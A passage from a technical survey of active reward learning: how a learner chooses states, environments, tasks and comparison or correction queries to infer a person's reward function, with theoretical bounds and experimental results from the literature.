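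Value at risk did better than the two forks might suggest, and Bajgar and colleagues call it a strong option. It is also simpler, because the learner doesn't have to simulate demonstrations. When each query asks for one action and the policy could start anywhere, these results give little reason to prefer the information-based methods.

With any of these methods, sampling rewards from the posterior in the 10 × 10 grid took about five minutes per query on a single processor thread. That is a long time for a person to wait between questions about single actions.

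### A bound of nine trillion queries

The 10 × 10 grid has 100 states and five actions, including staying in place. With β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the theorem's upper bound is about 9 × 10¹² queries, which would take about 290,000 years at one query per second. (With four actions, the bound would be about 1.5 × 10¹².) The variant weighted by expected visits met the same criterion by query 50.

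The bound is high because the proof assumes the worst at every step. It spreads the 10% risk evenly over all 100 states and assumes that the person takes the better action only 4% more often than the worse one. The best query is then guaranteed to give only 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits of information, while the learner could start with up to 3,170 bits of uncertainty. Even for the three rewards on the grass, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the next answer gives about 5,000 times as much information as the theorem guarantees.

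The theorem shows that PAC-EIG can't keep asking about the jail while asking about another state would help. It also bounds the number of queries by a polynomial in the size of the environment. Doubling the number of states quadruples the bound, as does halving ε when ε is small.

The theorem doesn't show that PAC-EIG is efficient, or even that it is better than asking at random. A learner that picks states at random has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the state in the first theorem, so the same argument gives it a bound only 100 times as large. The theorem also assumes that the learner can calculate information gain exactly, but an estimate from a few hundred samples could not detect a gain of 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits.

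The evidence for efficiency comes from the experiments. Their result at query 50 is for the weighted variant of PAC-EIG, whereas the theorems cover the plain version. The criterion also allows a 10% chance of high regret, and 16 runs are too few to check that the failure rate stays within this limit. If the true rate were 10%, all 16 runs would still succeed about 19% of the time.

### One action or a whole demonstration?

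A driver would find it more natural to drive for a minute than to name the right action in dozens of unrelated snapshots. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of query using expected information gain about the reward. A whole demonstration, which contained 8.8 actions on average, taught the learner more than a single action but less than the same number of separately chosen actions. The learner chooses only the state where a demonstration starts. The person's actions and chance determine the later states, many of which may be uninformative.

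Whether to ask for a single action or a whole demonstration therefore depends on how much effort each takes the person. If most of the effort goes into setting up the scene, a whole demonstration is the better choice. In the grid with the jail, nearly all of the information came from a few states, so single actions worked almost as well as whole demonstrations.

The same paper reduces the number of simulations needed to choose the starting state for a whole demonstration. A simple learner simulates the same number of demonstrations from every starting state, including clearly useless ones. A learner can instead run a few simulations from each state, then run the rest from states whose information gain might still be the highest, given how uncertain the estimates are. The simple method needed about twice as many simulations to learn as much about the reward.

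### When the learner doesn't know the dynamics

So far, the learner has known the transition probabilities and has been able to start a demonstration in any state. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) drops both assumptions. Its learner always starts in the same state and has to travel to any other state to query the demonstrator there. In each state it visits, it observes which action an optimal demonstrator recommends and then where its own action leads.

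The learner needs to explore because it can misread the recommendations if it doesn't know the dynamics. In one of the paper's examples, a person recommends a path that leads to a carrot over one that leads to a treasure. The person may prefer the treasure but know that it is very hard to reach.

Their algorithm, AceIRL, is for tasks with a deadline after H steps. For each action a in state s at step h, it computes a limit C on the error in the reward. C starts at the largest value that the remaining steps could be worth and then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has tried the action at that step. The learner then adds up the uncertainty that lies ahead:

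Eₕ(s, a) = Cₕ(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Eₕ₊₁(s′, a′)

where P̂ is the estimated transition probability and E can't exceed the largest possible remaining value. This has the same form as Bellman's equation, with uncertainty in place of reward. The learner can therefore use any standard reinforcement learning method to plan a route to the places it knows least about. It stops when four times the total uncertainty at the starting state is at most ε.

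The simple version follows the route with the most uncertainty now. The full version instead predicts how much uncertainty will remain after the next batch of exploration, and it ignores states that only clearly bad policies would visit. Lindner and colleagues prove that both versions need at most on the order of H⁵R²SA/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where R is the largest possible reward. This matches their bound for a learner that can jump to any state and samples all states equally often.

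They then counted how many samples each method needed to bring the regret below 40% of the gap between the best and worst policies. These are the averages over 50 seeds:

| Environment | Jumping to any state, sampling evenly | Random exploration | AceIRL, simple | AceIRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
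| Chain | 78 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Small grid | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |
| Random environments | 22 | 22 | 23 | 21 |

In the first two environments, the full version needed about half as many samples as random exploration. It still needed almost six times as many as the learner that could jump, though both have the same worst-case bound. In the small grid and the random environments, planning the exploration made no clear difference.

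The results for the first two environments are for a learner that revised its plan every 50 runs. When it revised only every 200 runs, the full version did about as well as random exploration, and the simple version needed 52,000 samples on the four paths, almost three times as many as random exploration. It kept returning to places that had been uncertain when it made the plan, although it had already learned most of what it could there in the first few visits.

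## Choosing the environments and tasks in which to ask for a demonstration

To rule out rewards that fit everything the person does in one environment, a learner has to change the world the person acts in. It can change the dynamics, for instance by moving the walls of a maze, or keep the dynamics and change the task by adding a known reward to the person's own.

### A learner that can build any environment

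Amin and Singh start with an "omnipotent experimenter", a learner that can choose any transition probabilities. They assume that the reward depends only on the state, that the person always takes an optimal action, and that the learner sees the person's whole policy in each experiment.

The learner begins by pairing up the states. In each state, the person can only stay or move to the other state in the pair. If they stay, their state is at least as good as the other. With 100 states, one experiment makes 50 such comparisons. The learner then pairs up the 50 winners and repeats, finding the best state after seven experiments. It finds the worst state with seven more, keeping the losers instead of the winners.

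In each of the other 98 states, the learner then lets the person choose between staying forever and taking a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and otherwise to the worst, with no way back from either. In the standard form, where the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the gamble is worth p per step on average. If a state is worth 1/3, the person takes the gamble when p is 1/2, refuses it when p is 1/4 and takes it when p is 3/8. The learner can then conclude that the state is worth between 1/4 and 3/8. Six such experiments find its value to within 0.01. Since p can differ from state to state, the learner can run all 98 searches at the same time.

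This takes 20 experiments. In general, on the order of log(d/ε) experiments are enough to ε-identify the reward of d states. The number is small because each experiment shows what the person would do in every state. If the person had to make the choices one at a time, the same 20 experiments would take 786 choices.

### Choosing from a limited set of environments

Amin and Singh also study a restricted experimenter, who has to choose from a given set of environments, because some environments can't be built. For example, no one can build a maze in which a single step leads from one corner to the opposite one.

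Their learner measures its progress by the volume of the consistent set. For each available environment, it finds the policy the person might show there that would rule out the least volume, then picks the environment where this minimum is largest. This greedy rule looks only one experiment ahead, but its performance can be bounded because experiments have diminishing returns, meaning that the more results the learner already has, the less volume any given new result can remove. If the best possible strategy is guaranteed to remove a certain volume with n experiments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that volume with n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the volume at the start. For example, it needs at most 35 experiments to come within a thousandth of V of what the best strategy could do with five.

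Adding walls can help answer the earlier question of whether the person likes square y. In one of the paper's mazes, the person goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. If γ = 0.9 and no other square is rewarding, y must be worth at least 0.9⁷ (about 48%) as much as x.

Amin and Singh tested the rule on 10 × 10 grids in which one square was worth 10, five squares were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The learner could place walls, and it approximated the greedy rule with a sample of 10 mazes and 1,000 rewards. They measured the largest error in the reward of any square, averaged over 20 simulations. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5, even for the best of 100 mazes. After 25 mazes, the error was 0.27 for the greedy rule and 0.97 for the better of two random methods. The greedy rule had reached that level after 16 mazes, and the random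 methods seemed to have stopped improving.

All the learners in this test knew that no reward could exceed 10. An optimal demonstrator never reveals the scale of their reward, so without this limit no number of mazes could have distinguished rewards of 10 and 1 from rewards of 5 and 0.5.

### Adding a known bonus to the task

A learner can also find the scale of a person's reward by offering them something of known value. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, inferred an agent's reward from how it responded to added incentives. They were looking for incentives that would make the agent behave as someone else wanted, and in their experiments a few rounds were generally enough.

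In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the person maximises the sum of their own reward, which is the same in every task, and a task reward, which the learner knows. In the paper's driving example, the task reward is for parking successfully, while the person's own reward covers courtesy, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

If the learner can set the task reward, it can find the person's own reward by binary search. In each state, the person can stay or leave for a reference state, which is worth 0 and has no way out. Suppose a state is worth 0.3, and the learner knows only that it is worth between −1 and 1:

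| Bonus for the state | Total reward per step | Person's choice | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | stays | 0 to 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | leaves | 0 to 0.5 |
| −0.25 | 0.05 | stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| −0.375 | −0.075 | leaves | 0.25 to 0.375 |

Each bonus cancels the midpoint of the remaining range, so the person's choice shows which half contains the true value. After seven tasks the range is 1/64 wide, and its midpoint is within 0.01 of the true value.

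Seven tasks are enough however many states there are. The learner can set a different bonus in each state, and a demonstration here shows the whole policy, so each task lets the learner ask one question about every state. The number of tasks is therefore on the order of log(1/ε) and does not depend on d. The person's effort can still grow with the number of states. With 100 states, one of them the reference state, seven tasks involve 693 separate choices.

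The method also requires that the person value the bonus exactly as the learner assumes. A driver in a simulator who loses 0.25 points for using a lane may not care about the points, or may care about them far more than about the lane. The learner would then measure the person's reward in the wrong units.

### When the learner can't choose the tasks

An assistant usually cannot choose its tasks. In the version of the problem that Amin and colleagues call repeated IRL, the agent proposes a policy for each new task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε per step, the person objects and demonstrates what they would have done. The aim is to limit the number of these mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks.

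Their algorithm keeps track of the possible rewards with an ellipsoid:

1. Start with an ellipsoid that contains every possible reward.
2. In each task, act optimally for the reward at its centre.
3. After a mistake, compare the agent's policy with the demonstration. The demonstration is better by more than ε under the true reward, but no better under the reward at the centre. A flat cut through the centre therefore separates rewards that could be true from rewards that couldn't.
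4. Discard the half without the true reward, and draw the smallest ellipsoid around the other half.

Rewards very close to the true one are never on the wrong side of a cut, so the volume can't shrink forever. The number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

where d is the number of unknown rewards. This is on the order of d² log(d/ε). With ten unknown rewards and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1,571 mistakes. It is high because the new ellipsoid has to cover the remaining half completely and so includes much of what the cut removed. In ten dimensions, the proof guarantees only that each mistake reduces the volume by 4.4%.

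No algorithm can guarantee fewer than on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. The proof uses an adversary who asks about one state at a time and sets the task reward so that the agent has an even chance of being wrong. One pass through ten states halves every range, and the agent makes five mistakes on average. After about seven passes, the ranges are close to 0.01 and the agent has made roughly 35 mistakes. A learner that chose its own tasks would need only seven demonstrations, because it could ask about all ten states in each.

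An agent that makes few mistakes may not have learned the reward. If the same task came up every day, the agent could copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, but it would learn nothing more about what the person wants. Amin and colleagues prove that the reward at the centre is within ε of the true one only once no possible task could lead to another mistake.

They also consider a person who demonstrates a single run instead of a whole policy. The run should start from the state where the agent went wrong, since a run from the beginning might never get there. Because a single run depends on chance, the agent combines the runs from a batch of mistakes before making each cut, which multiplies the bound by a factor on the order of 1/ε².

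### What one wrong answer does

All these methods assume that the person never makes a mistake. A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, faced with the bonus of −0.25 in the table, would leave 38% of the time, because staying forever is worth only 0.5 more than leaving. If the person leaves, the learner would infer that the state is worth at most 0.25. No later answer could correct this, and the search would settle near 0.25 instead of 0.3.

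Binary search is especially vulnerable to mistakes because it tends to make each choice closer than the last, and a noisily rational person errs most often when a choice is close. A learner that allows for mistakes can instead use a posterior over rewards, which doesn't rule out a reward because of a single answer.

### Asking where the learner expects to do badly

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a posterior over rewards and assume a Boltzmann demonstrator. Their learner asks for a demonstration in the environment T that achieves

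max over T of min over π of E[V\*(r, T) − V^π(r, T)]

where the average is over rewards r from the posterior. For each environment, the learner finds the policy π with the lowest average regret, then picks the environment where even that policy has a high regret.

Take the three pairs of rewards for staying and going that fitted the same recordings from the working door: (1, 10.62), (0, 0.62) and (−5, −49.38). If they are equally likely, the scores are:

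| Environment | Average regret of trying to go | Average regret of staying | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door works | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Door sticks half the time | 13.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Slope | 14.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The learner won't ask for more demonstrations with the working door, since going is best under all three pairs. It slightly prefers the sticking door to the slope.

The score measures how much the learner could lose, not how much the person's behaviour would reveal. For the entropy-regularised person, one choice on the slope gives 0.68 bits of information about which pair is true, and one choice at the sticking door gives 0.29 bits. A whole demonstration at the sticking door could make up the difference, because the person often makes several choices there. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue for regret on the grounds that it avoids using demonstrations to learn parts of the reward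 that no good policy depends on. If the score is zero in every available environment, the posterior mean reward leads to the best policy in all of them.

They illustrate the method with a maze that has three goals and several strips of lava. In a fixed maze, the person always walks to the nearest goal, so the learner never finds the others. When the learner could move obstacles, it blocked the way to goals it had already found. After three mazes, with two demonstrations in each, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. Three randomly generated mazes didn't reveal all the goals.

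For larger problems, they replace the posterior with a set of separate estimates, one from each environment seen so far, which they compute with adversarial IRL. They tested this on a continuous maze and three simulated robots, changing the walls, the robots' bodies or gravity. Every method saw 50 demonstrations. These are the average scores in ten new environments, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert:

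| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Reward from random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Reward from one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copied actions from one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Demonstrations from several environments led to better rewards than the same number from one environment. The evidence that the learner should choose the environments is much weaker. Random choice did slightly better for two of the robots, and every difference between chosen and random environments was less than twice its standard error. For the Swimmer, copying the expert's actions beat every learned reward, apparently because changing its body and gravity hardly affected which actions worked.

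In the continuous maze, more demonstrations in one environment did not significantly improve performance. With chosen environments, performance rose steadily and levelled off at about 65% of the expert's after 25 demonstrations.

### Curvature as a measure of information

Other researchers choose environments by information instead of regret. Bajgar and colleagues' measure of expected information gain can rank both environments and starting states, but their experiments vary only the starting state. In *AMBER*, Nitschke and colleagues generate environments with an algorithm that, according to Villin and colleagues, maximises the entropy of the person's behaviour. That entropy equals the information gain if the person never acts at random, but otherwise it also includes their randomness, which is why an earlier learner got stuck asking about the jail.

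Villin and colleagues assume an entropy-regularised demonstrator with a known β and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The learner fits the weights by minimising a loss, and they measure information by the curvature of that loss. A few demonstrations are enough to estimate the reward in any direction where the loss rises steeply as the weights move away from their true values. If the loss is flat in some direction, the person behaves the same way all along it, so no number of demonstrations can determine the weights in that direction.

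In the grass-and-hall world, the direction that matters is v(grass), the number that recordings from the working door leave free. With β = 1, the curvature from a single choice is the square of how fast the log-odds of staying change with v(grass), multiplied by the probabilities of staying and going. If v(grass) is really 0, the person stays 80% of the time in each of these environments:

| Environment | Curvature per choice | Choices needed for a typical error of 0.1 |
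|---|---|---|
| Door works | 0 | no number is enough |
| Door sticks once in 100 attempts | 0.0000017 | 60 million |
| Door sticks half the time | 0.009 | 11,000 |
| Slope | 0.13 | 770 |

The learner adds up the curvature from all its demonstrations so far. It then scores each available environment by its information gain:

g(P) = max over u of (curvature of P along u) / (accumulated curvature along u)

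where u is any direction in which the reward can vary. Suppose there are only two directions, and the learner has accumulated a curvature of 8 along one and 0.5 along the other. A demonstration in environment A would add 2 and 0.1, and one in environment B would add 0.1 and 0.4. A offers more in total, but its score is only 2/8 = 0.25, while B scores 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The learner asks for three demonstrations in B. By then it has accumulated 8.3 and 1.7, B's score has fallen to 0.235, and it switches to A, which scores 0.241.

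In their experiments, Villin and colleagues use a variant that sums log(1 + ratio) over all directions instead of taking the largest ratio. The same guarantees hold for this variant, up to constants.

### The warm-up and the guarantee

The curvature depends on how the person behaves, which depends on the reward that the learner is trying to find. The learner therefore calculates the curvature from its current estimate of the reward. Early on, that estimate could be so poor that the learner would choose the wrong environments. Villin and colleagues' two-phase method starts with a warm-up, in which the learner cycles through all the available environments, and then switches to choosing them by information gain.

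They prove that after the warm-up, the worst regret in any available environment is at most on the order of

d⋆ d_U / n

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here n is the total number of demonstrations, and d_U is the number of independent directions that the available environments can reveal between them. The effective dimension d⋆ is at least d_U/β, and it's larger when the outcomes of actions are random. The bound holds if the warm-up takes no more than half of the demonstrations.

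The number of available environments affects only the length of the warm-up. For a learner that keeps cycling through the environments, the corresponding bound has their number in place of d_U. In theory, choosing environments is therefore better when there are many of them and few directions to learn, as when 1,000 road layouts reveal ten weights. This doesn't explain the savings in the paper's experiments, where every action in every state had its own weight. Those experiments used at most 100 environments, and by the earlier count of free numbers, a single open maze can reveal about 200 directions.

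The theoretical warm-up is also too long to use. With the experiments' settings of β = 20 and 100 steps, the guarantee would apply only after more than a billion demonstrations, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the budget for the warm-up instead.

For an environment outside the available set, the bound includes the additional bias mentioned earlier. This bias is proportional to the new environment's curvature in the directions that no available environment reveals, and to the square of the largest possible size of the weights. A better selection rule can't reduce this bias.

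### How much choosing helps

Villin and colleagues compared selection rules on 100 mazes of 49 cells, each with the same three goals. The learner that used information gain from the start reached the same worst-case regret with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The two-phase learner caught up with the information-gain learner after about 60 demonstrations. Its warm-up took a third of the budget, so it had seen only about 33 of the 100 mazes, once each, before it began choosing mazes.

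They also compared the selection rules in the earlier test on 1,000 new environments, where the ten training environments differed from one another either about equally or very unequally. These are the worst regrets:

| How the learner chose environments | Equal differences | Unequal differences |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Warm-up, then information gain | 0.029 | 0.136 |
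| Regret, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Cycling | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One environment throughout | 0.182 | 0.244 |

When the environments differed about equally, choosing among them made little difference, and the information-based learner asked about each almost equally often. When the differences were unequal, the learner reduced the worst regret by about a third compared with cycling through the environments. It asked mostly about environments whose rewards transferred well to the rest, and about the one least like any other.

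The warm-up made the results worse in every maze test. In the random environments with unequal differences, a warm-up of a third of the budget increased the worst regret in the training environments by about 15%, and cycling throughout roughly tripled it. The method would probably work better in practice without the warm-up, even though the proof depends on it. Villin and colleagues suggest that the information gain may already favour directions that the learner hasn't covered, which is the purpose of the warm-up.

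Choosing environments is harder without the person's demonstrations. The learner can choose them all in advance by calculating the curvature as if every reward were zero. This worked fairly well in the random environments, but in the mazes it did worse than cycling. Where a wall will be informative depends on where the person wants to go, and the learner has no data on that before the first demonstration.

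### Why an unsolvable maze can be informative

In about a third of the mazes, walls cut off all three goals. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that such mazes give no information, and count them as a disadvantage of generating mazes at random. But Villin and colleagues' learner often chose such mazes.

An entropy-regularised person in an open maze picks every action equally often when the goals are out of reach, which shows that all the squares they can reach are worth the same. If waiting on some square earned even 0.1, then with β = 20 the person would be 7.4 times as likely to wait there on the last step as to take any other action. In a solvable maze, the person heads straight for a goal, so their actions reveal little about the squares off the route.

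Random behaviour in the jail was uninformative because every action there had the same result. In the unsolvable maze, different actions lead to different squares, so random behaviour is evidence that the person doesn't care which square they are on.

An optimal demonstrator with nothing to gain could do anything, so the learner would have no basis for this inference. A real person might not wander evenly either. Someone who found every goal blocked might look for a gap in the wall, assume the software was broken, or give up and stand still, in which case the learner would conclude that they liked the square they were standing on. All the demonstrators in these experiments were simulated, so I would want evidence from people before letting a learner choose unsolvable mazes.

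### How cheap is a new environment?

The case for choosing environments assumes that changing one is easier than collecting a demonstration, as it usually is in a simulator. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that in open-world settings a different car, location or time of day counts as a new environment. They accept that building environments can be laborious and suggest offering the learner a few new ones in each round instead of the whole set. Villin and colleagues show that the learner can also collect a batch of demonstrations after each change without weakening the guarantee, as long as the batch isn't too large.

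Choosing an environment also takes computing time. To choose by regret, the learner has to find new policies for every available environment under every estimate so far, so the total work grows with the square of the number of rounds. The information-based method reuses policies the learner has already calculated while fitting the reward, but it still needs one policy for each environment. Villin and colleagues have tested it only in worlds with at most 49 states, with rewards that are linear in known features. They propose extending it to neural networks by calculating the curvature for the last layer alone, but haven't tested this.

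An environment change that is easy for the learner to make may also be hard for the person to adapt to. All these methods assume that the person knows the new dynamics and plans for them from the first step. But a driver who moves from a dry road to ice may brake too late out of habit until they adjust. A learner that took this for a preference would underestimate how much the driver cares about avoiding collisions. Practice runs could prevent this error, but they take time that choosing environments is supposed to save.

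## Asking for comparisons and corrections as well as demonstrations

A learner can ask the same person a different kind of question instead of changing the environment. It can show the person two recordings and ask which is better, ask them to correct a recording, or ask whether a recording was good enough. The person doesn't have to adapt to new dynamics, or even be able to do the task.

### What unlimited comparisons determine

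The usual model of a comparison is the Boltzmann model again. If recordings A and B contain total discounted rewards G(A) and G(B), the person prefers A with probability

exp(β G(A)) / (exp(β G(A)) + exp(β G(B)))

Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited answers of this kind would determine the reward of every transition that can happen in the environment, provided the recordings can be of any length and the learner knows β. There would be no remaining ambiguity from potential shaping, or even from an added constant.

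The robot on the grass shows why. Three pairs of rewards fitted the same demonstrations from the working door. Suppose the learner shows the person one recording with a single step of staying on the grass and another with two such steps. The second contains an extra 0.9 r(stay), so with β = 1 the three pairs predict different answers:

| r(stay) | r(go) | Prefers two steps, judging only the recording | Prefers two steps, also counting what could come next |
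|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.62 | 71% | 49% |
| 0 | 0.62 | 50% | 49% |
| −5 | −49.38 | 1% | 49% |

This depends on how the person reads the question, as the last column shows. Someone who thinks "but from there the robot can still go to the hall" adds the best value still available from the end of each recording to that recording's total reward. The potential shaping then cancels, as it does in demonstrations, and the answers no longer distinguish the three pairs.

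Comparing complete runs avoids this confusion but reveals less. Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons can't determine potential shaping when the shaping function has the same value in every starting state. The comparisons can't distinguish the three pairs either if every run starts on the grass, but they can if some runs start in the hall. A run spent entirely on the grass is worth 10, 0 or −50 under the three pairs, and a run in the hall is worth 0 under all of them.

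Comparisons have another advantage when rewards depend on the next state. A demonstration reflects only the average reward of an action, because the person has to choose before knowing what will happen. Comparisons can use recordings of what did happen. For example, the learner can ask separately about attempts when a door opened and attempts when it stuck. This doesn't help if the door has never stuck, because the learner has no recording of that to show.

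A person who compares outcomes without ever making a mistake reveals how they rank them but not how strongly they prefer one to another. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between gambles supply most of this missing information, determining the reward except for its scale and the same kind of shaping that comparisons of complete runs leave undetermined.

### Asking about two poor outcomes

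We can learn little from demonstrations about how bad an outcome is if people avoid it. In the earlier trapdoor example, no realistic number of demonstrations could show whether each step in the cellar earned −2 or −20.

Suppose the learner knows that breaking a wheel earns −10, and asks the person whether one step in the cellar is better or worse than a broken wheel. With β = 1, the person prefers the cellar 99.97% of the time if the step earns −2 and 0.005% of the time if it earns −20, so one answer is almost enough to tell which of these two rewards is right.

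The same kind of question could help with the careful commuter, whose recordings never contained a child running into the road. A simulator can generate two collisions that the commuter would never demonstrate, and the commuter can say which is worse.

### At most one bit per answer

An answer with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, so there is a lower limit on the number of comparisons the learner needs, however well it chooses them.

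Suppose a reward has 10 weights between −1 and 1, and the learner must estimate each to within 0.01. Dividing each weight's range into intervals of width 0.02 gives 100 intervals per weight and 100¹⁰ combinations. Identifying the right combination takes 10 log₂ 100, or about 66.4 bits. Each comparison gives at most one bit, so the learner needs at least 67 comparisons.

The learner needs more answers if the person makes mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the question, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, and the learner needs at least about 125 answers. Questions with more possible answers can reduce this number. Picking the best of four recordings carries up to two bits, so 34 answers could be enough. Ranking all four carries up to 4.6 bits, so 15 could be enough, but each ranking takes the person longer.

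A real learner will rarely reach these limits. To get a full bit, it has to find a question that splits the remaining possibilities in half and that the person will answer without hesitation.

### Choosing questions that people can answer

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, choose comparisons by volume removal. The learner keeps a weight for every candidate reward and, after each answer, multiplies it by the probability of that answer under that reward. The volume removed is the total weight lost. Before asking, the learner expects to remove

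1 − Σ p̄(q)²

where p̄(q) is the probability of answer q, averaged over the candidate rewards. With two possible answers, the score is highest when the learner thinks they are equally likely.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, point out a serious flaw in the method. It always gives the highest possible score to a comparison between two identical recordings, because the person picks each one half the time. They add that the method works in practice only because the search for the best question usually gets stuck on a different one.

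Even when the recordings differ, the question may be very hard to answer. Suppose a robot is learning how fast a person wants it to move, and all speeds from 0 to 10 m/s are equally likely at first. Volume removal could lead it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, which look the same.

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which Bajgar and colleagues later used to choose starting states. This measure excludes uncertainty that comes from the person's own hesitation, so a question scores well if the learner can't predict the answer but the person is sure of it.

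For example, suppose the learner thinks an apple is equally likely to be worth one pear or four, and a pear is worth 1 to a person with β = 1:

| Question | Picks the first if an apple is worth 1 | Picks the first if an apple is worth 4 | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pear or an identical pear | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| An apple or 2.5 pears | 18% | 82% | 0.5 | 0.31 bits |
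| Ten apples or 25 pears | 0.00003% | 99.99997% | 0.5 | 1.00 bits |

Volume removal gives all three questions the same score. Information gain gives the highest score to the last one, where the person would lose the most by answering wrongly. But whether that question is the easiest depends on the model of how people choose. A real person might find ten apples and 25 pears harder to compare, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as this model.

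In simulations of four control and robotics tasks, people modelled this way averaged 2.8 to 3.5 mistakes per run when questions were chosen by information gain, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 for volume removal. Adding an "about equal" option roughly halved the mistakes for both methods. It also sped up learning with volume removal, because identical recordings no longer get the highest score.

The user study had 15 participants for two simulated tasks, driving and tossing objects into baskets, and 12 for a real robot arm reaching around obstacles. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also said significantly less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and significantly preferred the behaviour the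 robot learned from the information-gain questions.

The study compared information gain only with volume removal, which is a weak baseline because of its known flaw. In the simulations, Bıyık and colleagues also tried random questions, and information gain led to only slightly fewer mistakes than random questions did.

They also give a rule for when to stop asking questions. The learner subtracts a penalty for the person's time from each question's information gain, and stops when no question has a positive result. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so if no single question has a positive result now, the learner can't expect a longer series of questions to have one either. But someone has to set the penalty by deciding how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth. The rule also doesn't check whether the learner's regret is low, so it may stop a learner that is still likely to act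 badly if the penalties for the remaining questions are too large.

### Choosing the kind of question

A learner can easily choose which comparisons to ask for, but each answer provides little information. A demonstration can provide a lot, but the learner doesn't control what the person happens to show. DemPref, a method from Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), therefore uses both. It forms a rough estimate of the reward from a few demonstrations, then refines it with comparisons chosen by volume removal. Its successor, by Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2022), chooses the comparisons by information gain instead.

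It makes sense to collect demonstrations before comparisons, because the learner can then choose comparisons that address whatever the demonstrations left open. If the comparisons come first, some of them will cover things the demonstrations would have shown anyway.

A fixed order can still waste questions. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022), in *INQUIRE*, let the learner choose between four kinds of question each time. To compare them, they describe every answer as a set of paths that the person accepts and a set that the person rejects:

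| Kind of question | What the person does | Accepted | Rejected | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Shows a path from the present state | That path | Every other path | 20 |
| Correction | Changes the robot's path | The changed path | The original | 15 |
| Comparison | Picks one of two paths | The chosen path | The other one | 10 |
| Approval | Calls one path good or bad | That path if good, all others if bad | The rest | 5 |

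The probability of an answer is then

Σ over accepted paths of exp(β G) / Σ over all accepted and rejected paths of exp(β G)

so one formula covers all four kinds. A correction, for instance, counts as a comparison in which the person created the winning path. For each kind, the learner finds the question with the highest information gain, divides that gain by the logarithm of the cost, and asks the question with the best result.

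Dividing by the logarithm of the effort is an odd choice. A demonstration takes four times as much effort as an approval, but it needs only 1.9 times as much information to be chosen. If we multiplied all the effort values by ten, which only changes the unit, the factor would fall to 1.4. Dividing by the effort itself would avoid this dependence on the unit and measure information per unit of effort.

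When all questions cost the same, the learner usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. DemPref uses the same order but starts with three demonstrations. In a task where demonstrations weren't possible, the learner asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 questions, then for comparisons. When it took costs into account, it asked for many more approvals.

Over 20 questions in each of four simulated tasks, INQUIRE learned better on average than DemPref and than learners that used only one kind of question. Its advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same state, where a second demonstration mostly repeats the first. INQUIRE chose its comparisons by information gain and DemPref by volume removal, so part of INQUIRE's advantage over DemPref may come from better comparisons rather than a better mix of question types. The results are also limited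 because a simulated teacher gave all the answers, and its demonstrations and comparisons were always the best available. The costs of 5 to 20 were only examples, and people would have to supply the real ones.

Mixing kinds of question doesn't always reduce ambiguity about the reward function. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources of data narrow it down further together than either does alone if each resolves an ambiguity that the other doesn't. But they find that in a single environment, most sources leave similar ambiguities. A mixture may therefore save the person time without revealing anything that one kind of question wouldn't eventually reveal.

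### Critiques, and comparisons between reward functions

An approval applies to a whole path, so it doesn't show which part was bad. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018), the robot shows a path of its own, and the person divides it into good and bad segments. To choose which path to show, the robot predicts how the person would mark each possible path and picks the one whose critique it expects to be most informative.

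Labelling each segment of a five-segment path as good or bad can provide up to five bits, compared with one for approving or rejecting the whole path. A critique is also easier to give than a demonstration for someone who can recognise bad parking but can't park. But the person has to interpret the question the way the learner expects. If a car brakes hard because it was going too fast, the person might mark the braking as bad, or only the speeding that made it necessary.

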